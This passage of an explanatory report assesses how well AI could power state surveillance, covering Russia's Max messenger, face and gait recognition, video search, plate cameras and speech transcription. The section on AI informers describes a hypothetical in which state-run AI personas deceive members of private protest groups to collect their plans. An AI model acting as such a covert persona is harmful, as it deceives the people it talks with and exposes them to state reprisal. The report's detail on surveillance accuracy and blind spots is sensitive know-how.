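Russia has instead pushed its population towards Max, a messenger without end-to-end encryption developed by the Russian company VK. Since September 2025 every smartphone and tablet sold there has had to come with it. The authorities blocked Signal in 2024 and WhatsApp in February 2026, and began blocking Telegram on a large scale in March 2026. Russians increasingly need Max for government services, including enrolling a child in school, according to InterSecLab's *The Max Messenger* (2026). CNews' *Российских чиновников принудительно загонят в «Макс»* (2026) reports that by 2030 civil servants will have to use only Russian messengers for work.

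The pressure has worked. Max had more than 90 million daily users by October 2026, according to company figures published in the government newspaper Российская газета (*Аудитория MAX превысила 90 миллионов пользователей*, 2026). A digital affairs official in Tatarstan acknowledged that the restrictions explained Max's growth, but added that so many people would not use a wholly inconvenient service (Вечерняя Казань, *В Минцифры Татарстана связали популярность «Макса» с запретом мессенджеров*). Apple removed Max from its App Store in June and cut off its notifications on iPhones, but this evidently did not prevent widespread use (The Moscow Times, *Apple Removes Kremlin-Backed Messaging App Max From App Store*, 2026).

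InterSecLab examined the app's traffic between March and May 2026 and found that VK's servers can read every message. VK also transcribes voice messages on its servers and receives the user's whole address book, with names and numbers. VK can change what the app does for a single account without an update, so two people with the same version may be running different software. The app stopped working when it detected a VPN, which many Russians use to reach blocked websites. InterSecLab collected no evidence that VK or the state had used any of these functions against a particular person.

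### AI informers in private groups

Encryption does not protect a group from its own members. Ball imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas, each with months of posting history. They join the Signal and Telegram groups that organise protests, then collect meeting places and unguarded remarks. He presents this as a hypothetical but argues that the technology already exists. Current language models can write the messages, but it is less certain how long a persona would last among people looking for informers.

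The Stasi's figures show why numbers matter. If one East German in 89 was an informer, as the higher count has it, and informers had been spread at random, the chance of finding at least one in a group of 20 would have been

1 − (88/89)²⁰ ≈ 20%.

In a group of 200 it would have been about 90%. The Stasi had to recruit each informer and have an officer meet them. A state using software could try to enter every open group at once, at little extra cost for each one. It would have less success with a circle of friends who admit only people they have met, because a persona cannot meet anyone in person. If the personas became public knowledge, larger groups might stop admitting strangers too. That would make the groups harder to infiltrate but also slower to grow, and the slower growth might suit the state just as well as infiltrating them.

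### Life that leaves no record

Even a messenger as widespread as Max carries only a small part of what people say. Its users send 1.9 billion messages and make about 34 million calls a day, according to Российская газета. That is about 21 messages per daily user. If every call connects two users and lasts five minutes, the average user spends just under four minutes a day on Max calls, about 3% of the two hours of daily talk assumed earlier in the calculation for human listeners.

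Much of the missing 97% would be of little use to the state because it is about everyday matters such as dinner and the children. People who want to organise a march across several cities have to write or call. But a small group that meets in person can plan a good deal without producing any text or audio for a state to search.

Many of these conversations happen near a smartphone, but a state can use its microphone only if software on the phone records the sound and sends it out. InterSecLab found code in Max that passes live audio to a model on the phone during calls, which is far less than recording the room all day. When someone withdraws cash and gives half of it to a striking neighbour, the bank records only the withdrawal. On a footpath without cameras, phone location data may show that two people were near each other, but not whether they spoke.

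People also change what they say when they think someone is listening. If they praise the government in every recorded conversation, the state can collect all their words and still not learn what they believe. That may be enough for a regime that mainly wants silence, but one that wants early warning of unrest has made its own data worse, and more accurate transcription does not fix this.

### Which gaps better AI would narrow

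Better AI can extract more from records that a state already has. It can use patterns in the times of calls and messages, the size of groups and the movements of their members to infer what an encrypted conversation was probably about. But it cannot find differences that the records don't contain. Suppose 100 people ring a banned union organiser, 30 of them about a strike and 70 about a flat he is letting. If their records are identical, no model can use them to tell the two groups apart, and flagging all 100 as strike callers gives a precision of 30%. SKYNET had a similar problem with the journalist Ahmad Zaidan, whose travel and calls resembled a courier's. A state may be able to separate such people by joining several streams of data into one profile, but only if those streams contain a relevant difference between them.

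AI personas can go further, because they obtain words the state did not already have. They could make large, open groups unsafe even if the state did not break their encryption. Neither method recovers an unrecorded conversation between two old friends in a kitchen. The state needs a microphone in the room or one of the friends as an informer for that. It would have to restrict cash to see what people now use it to buy. It would have to install sensors or force everyone to carry a tracking device to follow people where there are no sensors now.

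## Recognising people and events on camera

Street footage is of little use to a state until a person or software works out who was there and what they did. The London trials tested only a limited version of this task, because the cameras only had to pick out people on a police watchlist. To monitor everyone, a state needs to identify every face, which means comparing each passer-by with the whole population.

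### How a face search works

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public tests of face recognition. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), by a NIST scientist, describes the steps that the software follows.

1. Detection: the software finds each face in the picture, then crops and straightens it.
2. Embedding: a neural network turns the face into a list of numbers. Developers train the network on several pictures of each person, so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists.
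3. Comparison: the software compares the new list with those in the gallery and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. Threshold: it reports the enrolled people whose scores reach a level that the operator has chosen.

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, and the software scored a pair of embeddings by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results. A new face at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96 against an enrolled face at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.80 against one at (1, 0). With a threshold of 0.9, the software would report only the person at (0.6, 0.8). The score of 0.96 does not mean a 96% chance that the match is right. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) points out that developers use different scales. Only testing shows how often the faces of two different people reach a given score.

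The police can also search without a threshold and ask for, say, the eight most similar faces. This suits a detective who has one photograph and time to examine eight candidates. But the software returns eight people even when the suspect is not in the gallery, so a network that scans millions of faces a day needs a threshold.

NIST measures the errors with two rates. The false negative identification rate (FNIR), or miss rate, is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return the right person at or above the threshold. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return somebody at or above the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers FPIR but raises FNIR.

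Limiting false alarms can make a face search miss many more people. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, searched police portraits of 12 million people. Microsoft's algorithm ranked the right person first in all but 0.45% of searches. When the score threshold allowed only one false alarm in 1,000 searches, it missed the right person in 15.8%. In nearly all of these misses, it had still ranked the right person first, but with a score too low to trust without a human check.

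### Searching a whole country

A simple formula shows why larger galleries cause more false alarms. Let m be the false match rate, the probability that two different people's faces reach the threshold when the software compares them. An unenrolled passer-by avoids a false match with one enrolled person with probability 1 − m. If the comparisons are independent, the passer-by avoids all N enrolled people with probability (1 − m)^N, so

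FPIR = 1 − (1 − m)^N

which is close to Nm when Nm is small. The National Physical Laboratory's test of Corsight's software fits this well. A watchlist ten times as long produced ten times as many false alerts, and both results imply an m of about one in 100 million.

China and India each have about 1.4 billion people. To keep FPIR at 1% with that many enrolled, a state would need

m ≈ 0.01 ÷ 1,400,000,000 ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹²

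or about 7 in a trillion. At the setting in the laboratory's test, Corsight's software would match each unenrolled passer-by with about 14 strangers. The state could raise the threshold until m was low enough, but it would then miss more people. An algorithm from the Chinese company Yitu missed 1.6% of searches in a gallery of 1.6 million and 12.4% in one of 12 million, with FPIR held at 0.1% both times, as Grother and colleagues found.

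However, FPIR describes searches for people who are not in the gallery, and a country that photographs every adult for an identity card has very few such people. The software can then return the best match, since the right person usually scores higher than any lookalike. In the 2018 tests, Microsoft's algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.23% of searches with 1.6 million people enrolled and 0.45% with 12 million. If the failure rate kept growing at that pace, it would reach about 2% with 1.4 billion. Two data points are weak evidence for such a long extrapolation, but they suggest that a state could correctly identify most citizens from a good photograph. It would still need a threshold for foreign visitors, unregistered residents and faces too blurred to identify.

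The formula also fails when comparisons are not independent or when the software does not compare the search image with each gallery image separately. Identical twins match each other far more often than strangers do. Grother puts the share of people in East Asia who are identical twins at 0.3%, which would be about four million people in a population of 1.4 billion. Some software adjusts each score according to the rest of the gallery, raising a score that stands out and lowering the runners-up. Other software links similar embeddings in a graph and moves from neighbour to neighbour towards the closest match, so it never examines most of the gallery. According to NIST, some of these programs have a false alarm rate that stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. The formula overestimates their false alarms, and only a test on a very large gallery can show by how much.

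Speed is a smaller obstacle. ROC (2025), an American developer, reports that its software searched 12 million faces in 1.45 seconds in NIST's test. At that rate, searching 1.4 billion faces would take just under three minutes, and a state could shorten this by splitting the database across many machines.

The state can also use phone locations to narrow the search. If mobile operators report that 5,000 phones were near a camera at noon, the software can first compare the faces there with the phones' 5,000 registered owners. To keep FPIR at 1%, m then has to be only two in a million, about 280,000 times higher than the 7 in a trillion needed to search the whole country. Even middling software can meet this limit with good photographs. In NIST's one-to-one tests of March 2026, the algorithm in 112th place missed 1.08% of matches between border photographs at a false match rate of one in a million,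 according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

Paperless boarding at airports works on the same principle, because the software has to consider only the passengers booked on a flight. On a street the shortlist is less reliable because it omits anyone who left their phone at home or carries one registered to someone else. The software may then match their face to the wrong person on the list. A state could search for these faces nationally, but only if it realised the first match was wrong.

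### Results on posed and unposed faces

Face recognition improved enormously when developers replaced older methods with deep neural networks. The best results Grother and colleagues list for police portraits, with one photograph enrolled per person, show this improvement.

| Year of software | People enrolled | Right person not ranked first | Missed at one false alarm per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
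| 2013 | 1.6 million | 4.1% | 9.7% |
| 2018 | 1.6 million | 0.23% | 1.6% |
| 2018 | 12 million | 0.45% | 10.7% |

Some of the misses in the largest gallery may be due to errors in the records rather than the software. If a database lists one man under two names, a search that finds his other record counts as a false alarm. Grother cites such errors, along with twins and siblings, as reasons why some pairs recorded as different people score as high as true matches. These scores push up the threshold for everyone, so the software misses more true matches.

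Progress continued after 2018. In February 2023, software from the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of portraits in NIST's test with 12 million people, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in all of NIST's newest portrait searches, including the one with 12 million people. It also said that its errors in matching visa photographs with border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The company gives no error rates, and it has an obvious interest in a favourable comparison.

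These results come from much better photographs than most street cameras can provide. According to NIST (2020), the low error rates depend on mostly excellent pictures of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. NIST (2021) removed some unsuitable images from its portrait tests, including tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs on the wall behind the sitter. That was reasonable for a test of portraits, but a camera over a shopping street will often film faces printed on T-shirts.

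Most face recognition software used to fail on faces seen from the side. Grother added his own 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people's portraits and searched for it using other pictures of himself. In 2023, the software found him from photographs with his head turned by up to 60 degrees. In the 2026 demonstration, it ranked him first with a high score even from a full profile. Other pictures still gave only a weak match or none among the top 50 candidates. Tests on one man's photographs can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they show that software can now sometimes recognise a person whose head is turned.

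Results for people who are not posing are worse, but have also improved. In *NIST's The 2017 IARPA Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC)*, which used unposed photographs, the winner of the one-to-one contest missed 22% of true matches at a false match rate of one in 1,000. In the National Physical Laboratory's 2026 test on London streets, the miss rate was 11% at a far stricter setting. That is still roughly ninety times Idemia's 2023 miss rate on portraits, although the two tests used different software, galleries and thresholds.

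A better model could reduce these misses, but some of the information is missing from the picture. A face only 32 pixels wide contains little to distinguish one person from another. Grother found that images of different people can also get high similarity scores at this size, so distance causes false alarms as well as misses. Sharper or closer cameras would help more here than better software.

Face searches can also miss people who have aged since their photograph was taken. Searches with a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose enrolled photographs had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. Other algorithms did much better, and a state could also fix the problem by requiring everyone to renew their identity photograph every few years.

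### Why some groups get more false alarms

A single m for the whole population hides large differences between groups. NIST measured these differences by searching good application photographs against border photographs of about 350,000 people born in East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. At the threshold used, one algorithm gave a false alarm in one of every 500 searches for unenrolled Eastern European women. The rate was about 19 times higher for West African women and about 200 times higher for East Asian women, for whom about two in five searches gave a false alarm.

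The composition of the gallery explains part of the gap. It contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, and false matches mostly occur between people of the same sex and region, so each unenrolled East Asian woman had more chances of a false match. But if we divide each group's false alarm rate by the number of its members in the gallery, the rate per comparison is still about 60 times higher for East Asian women.

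NIST blames the differences in false alarm rates on developers who do not train their algorithms on diverse faces or to equalise false alarms between groups. Poor photographs cannot be the main cause, because the photographs in this test were good. Better software can therefore fix much of the problem. Another algorithm in the same test kept every group's false alarm rate within three times the rate for Eastern European women. Differences in miss rates are generally much smaller, though underexposed pictures of dark skin can increase them.

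An operator can also set the threshold high enough to suit the group with the most false alarms, as NIST recommends, but the software will then miss more people in every group. If a state instead accepts the false alarms, they will fall mainly on groups that its software handles badly, and obeying the law will protect members of those groups less than it protects other people.

### Following a person between cameras

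Most street cameras will not capture a clear face. To follow someone from one camera to the next, software first tracks the person from frame to frame within each camera's view. It then makes an embedding of the whole body, which reflects clothing, build, hair and bags, and looks for a similar one on nearby cameras. Researchers call this matching "person re-identification".

Software can match a person across cameras more easily if it uses the time and place of each sighting. If a woman in a green coat walks out of one camera's view at noon and the next camera is 300 metres away, she will probably appear there between three and six minutes later. The software may have to choose among only forty people, few of them in green coats. It can follow her without identifying her. If it recognises her face on any camera along the route, the state can attach her name to the whole track.

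However, small errors accumulate. If each hand-off between cameras is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the software follows a person correctly through ten hand-offs in only about 60% of cases (0.95¹⁰). In the others, it may add part of a stranger's journey to that person's record. A clear face or a number plate on a later camera can correct the track, so a wrong hand-off matters less in a station with many good cameras than in a suburb with few.

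Accuracy also falls when software is used in places unlike those in its training footage. Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Person Transfer GAN to Bridge Domain Gap for Person Re-Identification*, found severe drops when they trained a model on one set of cameras and tested it on another. Lighting, viewing angle, background and clothing can all differ. A model that relies on bright summer shirts to tell people apart will be less accurate with a winter crowd in black coats. A state can reduce this loss by retraining the model on footage from its own cameras, but someone who changes coats out of view still removes much of the information the model uses.

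Software can recognise people by their gait, the way they walk, but it is less accurate when a coat covers their legs. It usually turns video of a person walking into a series of outlines and makes an embedding of how the outlines change over a few steps. *GaitSet* (Chao et al., 2019) trained a model on 74 people filmed in a laboratory and tested it on another 50. The model was right 95.0% of the time when they walked normally, 87.2% when they carried a bag and 70.4% when they wore a coat, because a coat hides the movement of the legs and changes the outline.

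The same method did far worse outside the laboratory. Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Gait Recognition in the Wild with Dense 3D Representations and a Benchmark*, trained it on footage of 3,000 people in a supermarket and tested it on another 1,000. It ranked the right person first less than half the time. Shoppers stop, turn, push trolleys and walk behind one another. Later models have passed 70% on this footage, but 1,000 people is a small gallery. Larger galleries contain more lookalikes, which makes national face searches difficult, and the problem would be worse for gait because it distinguishes people less sharply.

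### Searching footage for events

A state that knows who passed a camera still has to work out what they did. Until recently, software could detect only events its developers had chosen in advance, such as a car stopping in a bus lane. An officer can now ask a vision-language model, which takes images or video as well as text, to look for almost any event described in ordinary words.

The software usually prepares the footage before anyone searches it. It cuts the footage into scenes, perhaps at each change of view or every few seconds. A model then describes a few frames from each scene, for example as "a man in a yellow jacket puts a box into a white van", or converts them directly into an embedding. The software stores the result with the time and the camera that recorded it. When an officer types "someone loading a van at night", the software converts those words into an embedding, finds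 the scenes with the closest embeddings and returns the clips. A larger model can then examine the best candidates more slowly, as in the staged screening described earlier.

The index contains only what the models extracted. If the descriptions mention clothes and vehicles but not the badges on people's lapels, a later search for a banned party's badge will find little. The state would have to process the old footage again, if it had kept it. *Search over the Visual World* (2026), a paper on the VideoDB search system, therefore recommends several indexes of the same footage, such as one each for speech, objects and actions.

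The paper compares VideoDB with a commercial rival on more than 9,800 plain-language queries over four public video collections. The table shows the share of queries that returned the right result near the top.

| Right result among the first | VideoDB | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 65.8% |
| 3 | 83.4% | 77.1% |
| 10 | 91.2% | 89.1% |
| 50 | 96.1% | 96.4% |

An investigator who watched ten clips would therefore find the right one about nine times in ten. VideoDB combines general-purpose models without special training for video search, so a state would not need to build its own video model. The comparison is VideoDB's own, though, and the rival did slightly better over the first 50 results.

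These figures are of little use for judging automatic alerts. They measure how highly a system ranks a correct result when one exists, whereas a state watching for a rare event needs to know how often the software reports one when nothing has happened. Searching also gets harder as the collection grows. Ten thousand cameras produce 86 million ten-second clips a day, and a few thousand of these may resemble the right one closely enough to push it far down the list of results.

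Surveillance footage is also harder to analyse than much ordinary video, because people appear small, the camera is fixed and most of the time nothing happens. In *ForeSea*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,041 multiple-choice questions about recordings of crimes and other incidents. Some included a picture of a person and asked, for instance, when that person entered a building. The best system answered 66.0% of the questions correctly. It tracked the people in the footage, then retrieved the most relevant clips and passed them to a video model.

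The system was much worse at identifying where in the recording the answer appeared. On average, the overlap between its interval and the correct one was 13.6% of the total time the two covered. For two 20-second intervals, that is an overlap of about five seconds. The system might therefore direct an officer to roughly the right part of a recording, but it would often give the wrong seconds as evidence. The recordings averaged only six minutes, and a day's footage would contain many more wrong intervals for the system to choose from.

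Even so, such software can save a lot of work. *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) tested four small vision-language models on 950 crime videos, about 34 hours in total. Each model checked one frame per second for the kind of crime in question. The most reliable model flagged something in over 66% of the videos and reduced the time needed for human review by more than 85%. That is useful to a detective with many recordings to review, but the model flagged nothing in up to a third of the videos, and the frames it flagged were not necessarily the right ones.

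The detective in this test already knows which crime to look for, and every recording comes from a collection of crime videos, whereas a city's cameras record mostly innocent activity. At one frame a second, a camera produces 86,400 frames a day. If software wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would raise about 86 false alerts a day for each camera, or 864,000 across 10,000 cameras. Many would be repeats, since a man carrying a broom that looks like a rifle may stay in view for several minutes. Software could merge the repeats into one alert, but it would still have to find real incidents among many false alarms.

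### Flock's camera network

American police already use a simpler form of recognition on a very large scale. Flock Safety, founded in 2017, supplies roadside cameras that photograph passing vehicles. Its software reads the number plates and records details such as a car's make, colour and roof rack. Officers who don't have a plate number can now search for a vehicle by describing it in plain language.

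Number plates avoid most of the difficulties with faces. Each plate is meant to be unique and easy to read, and it looks the same from one day to the next. Software converts it into a short line of text, so a database can find it among billions of others without comparing embeddings. The software can still misread a plate. In 2023 police in Española, New Mexico, held two sisters at gunpoint after a Flock camera misread a 2 as a 7, according to local reports. But an officer can check for such errors by looking at the plate, which is much easier than judging whether two strangers' faces match.

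The network's reach comes mainly from police forces letting one another search their cameras, so an officer in one state can look for a car in many others. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported in November 2025 that it had obtained records of more than 12 million searches made by over 3,900 agencies in about ten months. More than 50 of these agencies had run searches connected with protests. An officer who wants to use the network against political activity therefore needs only a list of cars and a place to look for them, not software that can recognise such activity.

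A network of this kind can track a person's routine without watching them continuously. Records in a lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, showed that the city's more than 170 cameras had logged one resident's car 526 times in just over four months. That is about four times a day, probably enough to show when he usually left home and which parts of the city he visited. The records do not show who was driving or what he did after parking, and the cameras would have recorded nothing useful about him if he had taken the bus.

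### Brief actions, intentions and long periods

Actions that last a few seconds remain difficult for software to recognise because their meaning may depend on the order of the frames. *SOVABench* (Rabasseda, Nasrollahi and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on surveillance clips of opposite actions, such as loading and unloading a vehicle or opening and closing its boot. The models had difficulty telling these apart, though people can do so easily. A single frame of a man holding a box beside an open van could show either loading or unloading, so software that samples one frame a second may miss the movement that distinguishes them. Better video models and more frames should fix much of this weakness, but they would require more processing.

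A person's intentions, however, may not be visible in the picture. A man who hands an envelope to a neighbour could be repaying a loan or funding an illegal strike. If the two exchanges look the same, better video models cannot distinguish them, just as they cannot distinguish identical call records.

Repetition can make up for a high miss rate. Suppose a man visits a dissident's flat every Thursday for 20 weeks and the software recognises him 60% of the time. It will record about 12 of the 20 visits, enough to reveal the habit. But if 200 other people pass the door each day and the software mistakes one in 1,000 of them for him, it will also record about 28 false visits over the same period, more than twice the number it records correctly.

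The real visits all fall on Thursdays, while the false ones are spread over the week, so an analyst looking for a weekly pattern can probably find it. But if the errors come from one neighbour of similar build who goes to choir practice on Tuesdays, the software will produce a second pattern that looks just as convincing.

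## Turning speech into searchable text

Video seldom shows what people said, but a telephone tap, a voice message or a hidden microphone can capture their words. In the Stasi's day, somebody had to listen to the recordings. Speech recognition software now turns them into text, which a computer can search. The share of a population's recorded speech that a state can search therefore depends on how accurately the software transcribes it.

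### How software recognises words

Speech recognition software, or a recogniser, usually works in three steps.

1. It cuts the recording into overlapping slices of about a fortieth of a second and measures how loud each slice is at different pitches.
2. A neural network turns the slices into embeddings. It takes account of the sound on either side of each slice, because people pronounce the same letter differently in different words.
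3. A second network writes the text piece by piece, choosing words that fit both the sound and the words it has already written.

Suppose a caller on a crackling line says "meet me at the old mill". From the sound alone, the software gives "meal" a probability of 0.6 and "mill" 0.4. But after "meet me at the old", "mill" is much more likely than "meal", say 0.02 against 0.001. Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.008 for "mill" and 0.0006 for "meal", so the software writes "mill". Older recognisers did roughly this calculation, and newer ones learn to combine the same evidence inside a single network. The method goes wrong with unusual words, so if the caller is talking about a Mr Mihl, the software will probably still write "mill".

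Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose someone says ten words, "tell Karim we are meeting at the bakery on Sunday", and the software writes "tell Karen we are meeting at bakery on a Sunday". It has got one word wrong (Karen), left one out (the) and added one (a), so

word error rate = (1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 10 = 30%.

The word error rate can exceed 100%, because software can add any number of words that nobody said. The rate also counts every word equally. If the software's only mistake in a ten-word sentence was writing "Monday" for "Sunday", the error rate would be 10%, but police relying on the transcript would go to the bakery on the wrong day.

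### Keywords, transcripts and voices

A state can search speech without transcribing all of it. A keyword spotter detects listed words, or the sequence of sounds in a name. It can work on recordings too poor to transcribe, but officers usually have to decide beforehand what to listen for. With a full transcript, they can search for anything afterwards, and a language model can summarise the call.

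Speaker identification works out who is talking, whatever they say. The software makes an embedding of the voice and compares it with those of enrolled voices, much as face recognition compares faces. *ECAPA-TDNN* (Desplanques and colleagues, 2020) tested one such model on interviews with celebrities. With the threshold set so that the two error rates were equal, the model missed 0.87% of true matches and wrongly matched 0.87% of pairs of different speakers.

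With a database of a million voices, that setting would match each caller with about 8,700 strangers. But if a phone belongs to a household of four, the system can confuse the speaker with only three other people, and the chance of a false match is about 2.6%. Voice recognition is therefore good at confirming who is using a known phone. With a stricter threshold, it can also look for a few wanted people who have changed phones. It is much worse at identifying an unknown speaker from a whole country. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that police in the Chinese province of Anhui had collected 70,000 voice patterns by 2015, 35 times as many as the Stasi had in its voice bank.

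### The NSA's "Google for Voice"

The NSA searched recorded calls by computer for years before the public knew. The Intercept (2015) found no mention of speech recognition in the main official reviews of the agency's surveillance that followed Snowden's leaks.

The leaked documents describe three generations of software. With RHINEHART, introduced in 2004, analysts could search incoming calls or months of old recordings for words such as "detonator". The NSA designed RHINEHART's successor, VoiceRT, to index a million recordings a day and first used it in Baghdad. According to a note by GCHQ (2008), Britain's signals intelligence agency, VoiceRT could transcribe speech, search it phonetically, and identify speakers and languages. By 2013 the NSA had replaced VoiceRT with a faster system, apparently called SPIRITFIRE.

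Thomas Drake, who worked at the NSA until 2008, told The Intercept that after the September 11 attacks the agency was collecting more calls than it could listen to. Automatic transcripts were imperfect, he said, but he could search them and get far more out of the recordings. Analysts called the technology "Google for Voice". In one case, Persian-speaking analysts searched for "negotiations" and "America" and found a call in which an important Iranian target discussed the formation of a new Iraqi government.

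Internal memos included praise for such finds, but the passages The Intercept quotes include no figure for the calls the software missed. Dan Kaufman of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told The Intercept in 2015 that the government was getting good at transcribing news broadcasts but was "not very good" at transcribing telephone conversations, which are noisy and informal.

Speech recognisers transcribed intercepted calls poorly in British tests. *SIRDCC Speech Technology WG assessment of current STT technology* (2009) compares three recognisers on calls intercepted by GCHQ and the domestic security service, MI5. Most of the speakers had Northern Irish accents. After tuning, the best recogniser, which the NSA also used, had a word error rate of 60%, and the worst had 101%. GCHQ had used the best one since about 2004 and found its unaided transcripts too inaccurate to have any value.

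One caller said "i will expect a call maybe some time thursday morning". The 2007 version of the software transcribed this as "communal experts will but the coma mission and mourn". After training on intercepted calls, it got "call maybe some" and "morning" right, but it missed "thursday" and added a mention of a hospital.

Even so, GCHQ could use a recogniser with an error rate above 100% to find telephone numbers spoken by Caribbean drug smugglers. GCHQ adjusted the software to expect digits, in effect raising the second probability in the mill example. Accuracy also varied greatly from word to word. The recogniser caught "craic", an Irish word for fun, 16 times out of 17, though it got fewer than half of all words right.

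Much of the difficulty came from the training data. Developers had trained the software on public recordings of artificial conversations between paid volunteers, often American students. When the NSA tested such software on real American calls, the error rate was about 20 percentage points higher than on the public recordings. Training on the real calls removed 13 of those points. But GCHQ and MI5 had transcribed only 75 hours of intercepted speech, because careful transcription cost about £1,500 per hour of speech. The SIRDCC Speech Technology Working Group thought accuracy on intercepted calls might level off at around 80%.

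### Accuracy in different settings

Recognisers have since improved greatly, mainly because developers train larger networks on far more speech. OpenAI's Whisper is a useful guide to the remaining differences in accuracy, because *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford et al., 2022) reports tests of the same model on many kinds of English.

| Speech | Whisper's word error rate |
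|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clear readers | 2.7% |
| Telephone calls between strangers | 13.8% |
| Interviews with African American speakers | 16.2% |
| Meetings, a microphone on each speaker | 16.9% |
| Telephone calls between friends and relatives | 17.6% |
| Dinner parties | 25.5% |
| Meetings, one microphone across the room | 36.4% |

Whisper had already reached roughly 80% accuracy on family calls, the level the British group expected for intercepts, although these calls were public test recordings. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, released in July 2025, cut the error rate to 1.6% on audiobooks and about 10% on meetings with individual microphones. A state building a system now should do at least as well on similar English recordings.

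A state could transcribe calls even more accurately by training software on its own recordings. By 2017, Microsoft's researchers had reached an error rate of 5.1% on the calls between strangers, using software trained on many similar calls. Whisper, which had no special training for these calls, had a much higher error rate.

Distance from the microphone is harder to overcome. The table's two rows for meetings cover the same conversations, but moving the microphone across the room more than doubled the errors. Echoes blur the words, and several people may speak at once. In the 2024 CHiME-8 challenge, an academic competition, researchers transcribed office meetings full of interruptions. The best system got a little over a fifth of the words wrong with one microphone and about half as many with several. A police force with one bug in a noisy café would therefore gain more from a second bug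 than from better software.

Error rates also vary widely with dialect. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested five companies' recognisers and found an average error rate of 35% for black Americans and 19% for white Americans. The gap is wider in Arabic. On the Open Universal Arabic ASR Leaderboard (2024), a later version of Whisper got about 16% of words wrong in news broadcasts and about 70% in television series in eight spoken dialects, including Palestinian. Some of those errors are only spelling differences, because the dialects have no standard spelling, but these may also cause a keyword search to miss a word.

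Many people also switch languages in the middle of a sentence. On recordings of Singaporeans and Malaysians who mix Mandarin with English, recognisers trained for mixed speech still have error rates of roughly 15–25%. A recogniser that expects one language may write the other as similar-sounding nonsense.

Until recently, most of the world's languages had no speech recogniser. Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, covers more than 1,600 languages, including about 500 that no earlier system had transcribed. Meta reports a character error rate below 10% for 78% of the 1,600, but for only 36% of those with less than ten hours of training speech.

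Character error rates make the results look better than word error rates would. If one letter in ten is wrong and the mistakes are independent, a five-letter word has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of containing an error. In practice mistakes cluster, so fewer words contain one. Much of the test speech also came from people reading aloud or answering prompts, which is easier to transcribe than an argument on a mobile phone.

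Uyghur and Tibetan matter here because China watches their speakers so closely. Researchers at Tsinghua and Xinjiang universities have released a free collection of about twenty hours of Uyghur read aloud, and a state-funded Chinese project has worked on speech recognisers for both languages. Results on read sentences do not show how well the police can transcribe Uyghur telephone calls. But a state that records the calls itself would not be held back by a shortage of public data. The British group estimated that transcribing 300–400 hours would cost about half a million pounds, a trivial sum for a national police force.

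### Why repetition does not always help

A search can succeed even when the transcript is poor, because people repeat themselves. If the software loses each word with a probability of 20%, it misses a keyword said once 20% of the time. If the speaker says it three times and the errors are independent, it misses all three only

0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8% of the time.

But errors are rarely independent. A bad line affects the whole call, and a strong accent affects the same sounds every time. Suppose that 80% of calls are clear and lose 5% of words, while the other 20% are poor and lose 80%. The average loss is still 20%, but if a keyword is said three times in a call, the software misses all three about 10% of the time (0.8 × 0.05³ + 0.2 × 0.8³). That is about thirteen times as often as if the errors were independent. Nearly all the misses are in the poor calls, so someone who always calls from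 a noisy workshop may escape the search for months.

Errors also cluster around unfamiliar names. If the recogniser turns "Mihl" into "mill" once, it will probably do so whenever anyone says the name. An officer who knows the name can add it to the software's list, as GCHQ did with digits, but this does not help with names the police have not yet heard.

Adding words to the list also causes more false alarms. If the software wrongly detects a given keyword once every 100 hours, the 20 million hours of daily talk from the earlier calculation for human listeners would produce 200,000 false hits a day for that word alone.

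### What a language model can recover

A language model can often identify the subject of a call even if the most important word is missing from the transcript. For example, it can infer that a call is about a strike from mentions of the shift, the manager and the pickets. It can also correct mistakes that make no sense in context. Many newer speech recognisers, including Canary-Qwen, contain a language model for this reason.

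It is less useful for details that nothing else in the conversation reveals. From the improved British transcript, a model might infer that the caller expected to hear from someone one morning, but it could not infer that the morning was Thursday. Surnames and addresses are equally hard to infer, and a missing "not" can turn a refusal into a promise.

Language models can also make errors harder to notice. Anyone could see that "the coma mission and mourn" was wrong, but a modern recogniser tends to turn unclear sound into a plausible sentence. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said, and that 38% of these inventions were harmful, for instance because they described violence. The recordings included many people with a language disorder, whose long pauses seem to make inventions more likely,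 so the rate for ordinary calls may differ. If the state has kept the recording, an officer who listens to it can catch an invented threat.

### Unit 8200's archive of Palestinian calls

Israel's surveillance of Palestinian phone calls is the best-documented case of a state applying these tools to a whole population. The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call investigated it together in 2025, using leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

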